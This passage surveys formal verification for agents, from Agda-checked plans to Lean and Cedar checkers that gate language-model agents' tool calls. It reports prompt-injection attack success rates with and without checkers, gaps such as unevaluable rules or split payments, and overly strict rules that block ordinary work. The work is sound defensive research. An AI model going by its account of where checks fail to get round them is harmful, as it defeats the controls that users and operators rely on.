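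In the worked example, an agent walks to a room, approaches a block, picks it up, carries it back and puts it down. The theorem is that, in every fair run of the program, the agent eventually believes it has collected the block. Because the theorem is only about the agent's beliefs, it would still hold if a real gripper dropped the block on the way.

The proof assumes that each action has a single predetermined outcome, that only the agent changes its own mental state, and that the formal agent matches the GOAL program. Jensen had outlined a mechanical translation from GOAL code in earlier work but did not formalise it. The framework takes about 2,400 lines and the example another 1,100, which load in about a minute. The logic covers one agent at a time and is propositional, so a rule about "any payment above 100" would need a separate symbol for every amount.

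### Plans as Agda programs

A plan is simpler than an agent program because it is a fixed list of actions from a known starting state. Planners, the programs that search for plans, usually read problems in PDDL, a standard language that gives each action a precondition and an effect. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, translated PDDL into Agda. In simplified notation, picking up a block `x` becomes:

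```
pickUp x
  constraints: none
  before:      + clear x,    + onTable x,  + handEmpty
  after:       + holding x,  + clear x,    - onTable x,  - handEmpty
```

A plus sign marks a fact as true and a minus sign marks it as false. Constraints are conditions such as "x and y are different", which this action doesn't need.

If blocks a and b are on a table and the goal is to have a on b, the plan is to pick up a and put it down on b. The plan's specification is a type, P ⇝ Q, where P describes the starting state and Q the goal. In Agda, a proof is a program whose type is the statement it proves, so a proof that the plan works is a term whose type states that this plan leads from P to Q. A script generates this term, and Agda checks it. If a bug in the script's proof generator produces an incorrect term, Agda rejects it. But the same script also translates the PDDL file, and Agda can't detect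 a wrong precondition in the translation.

Hill and colleagues proved in Agda that if the term type-checks and the world satisfies P, then carrying out the plan produces a world that satisfies Q. The theorem assumes that the "action handler", the function that performs the actions, is well-formed, meaning that every action has the effect its description states and changes no other facts. For a robot, this means assuming that the gripper and motors work as described and that nobody else moves the blocks.

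In tests on four standard domains, with plans of 9 to 24 actions, generating a proof took less than 0.1 seconds and checking it took 10 to 42 seconds. The proof for the longest plan had nearly 900 steps, of which 838 only showed that a fact still held after an action that didn't affect it. Dependent types also make it easy to add limits. In one extension, the handler takes a world with n + 1 units of energy and returns one with n, so it can't perform an action when no energy is left.

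The translation exposed an ambiguity in PDDL. In a logistics domain, moving a car deletes the fact that it is at the old place and adds the fact that it is at the new place. If both places are the museum, the effect deletes and adds the same fact, and the result depends on which happens first. PDDL doesn't specify the order, so each planner's developers have to choose one. In the Agda version, the car would be both at the museum and not at the museum, which isn't a valid state. An author can exclude this case by adding a constraint that the two places differ.

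### Checkers for language-model agents

Nobody has a comparable definition of what a language model will do next, so the Lean work on such agents mostly concerns a checker between the model and its tools. These tools are functions the model can call, for example to send a message or change a booking.

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. Its designers modelled it in Lean and proved properties of the design, according to *Cedar* (2024), but the version that people run is written in Rust. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, note that differential testing, which compares two programs on the same inputs, connects the two. The payment rule in Cedar would be:

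```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 100 }
unless { context.approved };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule whose evaluation fails. This could be dangerous here, because if a request for 500 arrives without the `approved` field, the `forbid` rule can't be evaluated and a general `permit` lets the payment through. The schema, which lists the fields that rules may use, should make `approved` compulsory, and the host program should reject requests that don't fit the schema. Cedar also keeps no state between requests, so the host has to record approvals and fill in the field correctly. The two-state part of the checker is therefore outside Cedar and its proofs.

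*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) keeps the memory of earlier calls inside Lean. Its rules can refer to this history with three operators, `PREVIOUS` (true at the last relevant event), `ONCE` (true at some earlier event) and `SINCE` (true ever since some earlier event). The checker allows a call if some permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no rule fails to evaluate. For example, it blocks a payment if a field that a rule needs is missing. The central theorem is that, for every history, the program that evaluates the rules agrees with a separate definition of their meaning in LeanLTL. Lean checks the proofs when it builds the policy, so no proof has to be found while the agent is working.

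The guarantee assumes that the checker receives accurate information about the environment and that every call with consequences passes through it. Sankar and colleagues tested the checker with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on two benchmarks, τ²-bench and DTap. τ²-bench consists of customer-service tasks. DTap includes attacks meant to make the agent misuse its tools, either through the user's request (direct) or through text that a tool returns (indirect). In the guarded runs below, each refusal included an explanation of the rule.

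| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |

On τ²-bench, the unguarded models made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and the guarded ones made none. The theorem implies that there should be none, so the result mainly tests the software around the checker. The DTap results depend heavily on the policy. The agent had no permission to change anything in those runs, which stopped many attacks and most ordinary work. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely need changes. On those tasks, the success rate for ordinary work stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The checker can't stop harm in the text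 of a reply, and attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the checker, compared with 41.0% without it.

Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100, a request to spend 70 could be changed to 40. Of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, the search found an alternative and proved it was permitted in 88, usually within milliseconds. The search took place after the agents' runs had ended, so it isn't known whether the alternatives would have helped them.

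Agents that run shell commands pose a further problem, because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. Sistla and colleagues run each command in a disposable copy of the file system, record its system calls and translate them into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Their Lean state attaches a label to each file. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential inventory over it, then tries to upload the file again with the same command. Copying changes the file's label, so the checker allows the first upload and refuses the second.

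Users can prove in Lean that a policy maintains an invariant, for instance that the agent never uses the network after reading a sensitive file. The proof covers runs of any length, but it assumes that the translation from system calls to abstract actions, the operating system and the tracing software are correct. On two coding benchmarks, the checker blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes actions it can't trace, such as some database queries, and attacks that break no rule about data or privileges.

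### Certificates for each action

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) produces a record of each action as well as a decision. An action certificate contains the states before and after the action, with proofs that a precondition held before it and a postcondition held after it. A trajectory certificate links action certificates so that each action starts in the state where the previous one ended. The Lean theorem that every step in such a trajectory is safe uses no axioms.

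"Safe" here means only that the stated conditions hold, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. In the simplified definition that Koomullil prints, the conditions are fields of the certificate, so whoever builds one could choose a precondition that is always true. Someone must therefore also check that the certificate uses the organisation's own conditions. The postcondition comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, so the precondition has to block it.

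Koomullil planned to test the preconditions on file operations by tricking GPT-5 into proposing unsafe actions, but GPT-5 refused over 95% of the time, so Koomullil gave 18 unsafe proposals directly to the checker. The checker blocked 12 of them (67%), short of the 95% target set in advance, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. The checker also allowed all six legitimate changes. The six unsafe proposals it missed broke no stated condition. Five were deletions within the policy's limit of five, and one moved a recently changed file, although the rule on file age covered only other operations.

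### Whether the formal rule matches the written one

The payment checker has the same weakness. `Safe` accepts the trace "approve, pay 500, pay 9000". If the person who wrote the rule meant one approval per large payment, the formal rule is wrong, even though the theorem about `run` is still true. To fix this, the checker would return to "not approved" after each large payment, and `Safe` would require an approval since the previous large payment. Sankar and colleagues go further by making each confirmation valid for one exact action, and only once. Neither version stops an agent from splitting a payment of 180 into two of 90.

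Since organisations write most of their rules in ordinary language, several groups use language models to translate them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have one model write Cedar rules. Cedar's tools then check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and a second model checks whether the result matches the original text. Cedar's tools would catch "above 100 and below 50", but only the second model could catch a limit of 1,000 where the text has 100, and it can also make mistakes.

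Mondl and colleagues tested this on 88 rules for a medical-records agent, 23 of which earlier researchers had coded by hand. When they replayed recorded runs on ordinary tasks, the Cedar policy blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs that tried to change a record. They interpret this as better coverage of the written policy, but a rule that forbade every change would block 100% of them. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to ask for confirmation before a change. Perhaps the recorded agents never did either, in which case the rules may be faithful. Replaying some runs in which the agent did both would show whether the rules wrongly block them. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete, or report what share of the rules were mistranslated.

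Sankar and colleagues, who had a model draft their rules and then corrected them by hand, provide some indirect evidence. Two of their 45 rules for τ²-bench are stricter than the written policy, and these accounted for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls (about 10%). To look for rules that were too permissive, they had a language model judge whether the calls that went through broke the written policy. It flagged 6.5% of guarded runs, compared with 9.7% of unguarded ones. The 6.5% is not an error rate for the translation, because only some of the flagged runs involved requirements that the Lean policy left out. An audit found that in others the judge had ignored evidence, for example that a customer was abroad and entitled to roaming, or the simulated confirmation screen had recorded consent incorrectly.

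Users tend to complain when a rule is too strict for the agent to do its job, but a rule that is too loose may go unnoticed until an attack succeeds. Trying to prove an invariant can expose a loose rule earlier, since the proof fails where a rule is missing. Writing the specification in a prover can also reveal mistakes. *PerMIT* (2026), whose Lean code concerns the memory of language-model agents, comes with a list of corrections found this way. For Cedar, two people could formalise the same text separately and use Cedar's solver to search for a request that only one version allows. Any such request shows that someone misread the text or that the text is ambiguous.

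An easier test is to ask the author of a rule to mark a dozen short traces as allowed or forbidden before anyone formalises the rule, then run the checker on those traces. For the payment rule, they should include "approve, pay 500, pay 9000" and "pay 90, pay 90", because the written sentence doesn't settle either case.
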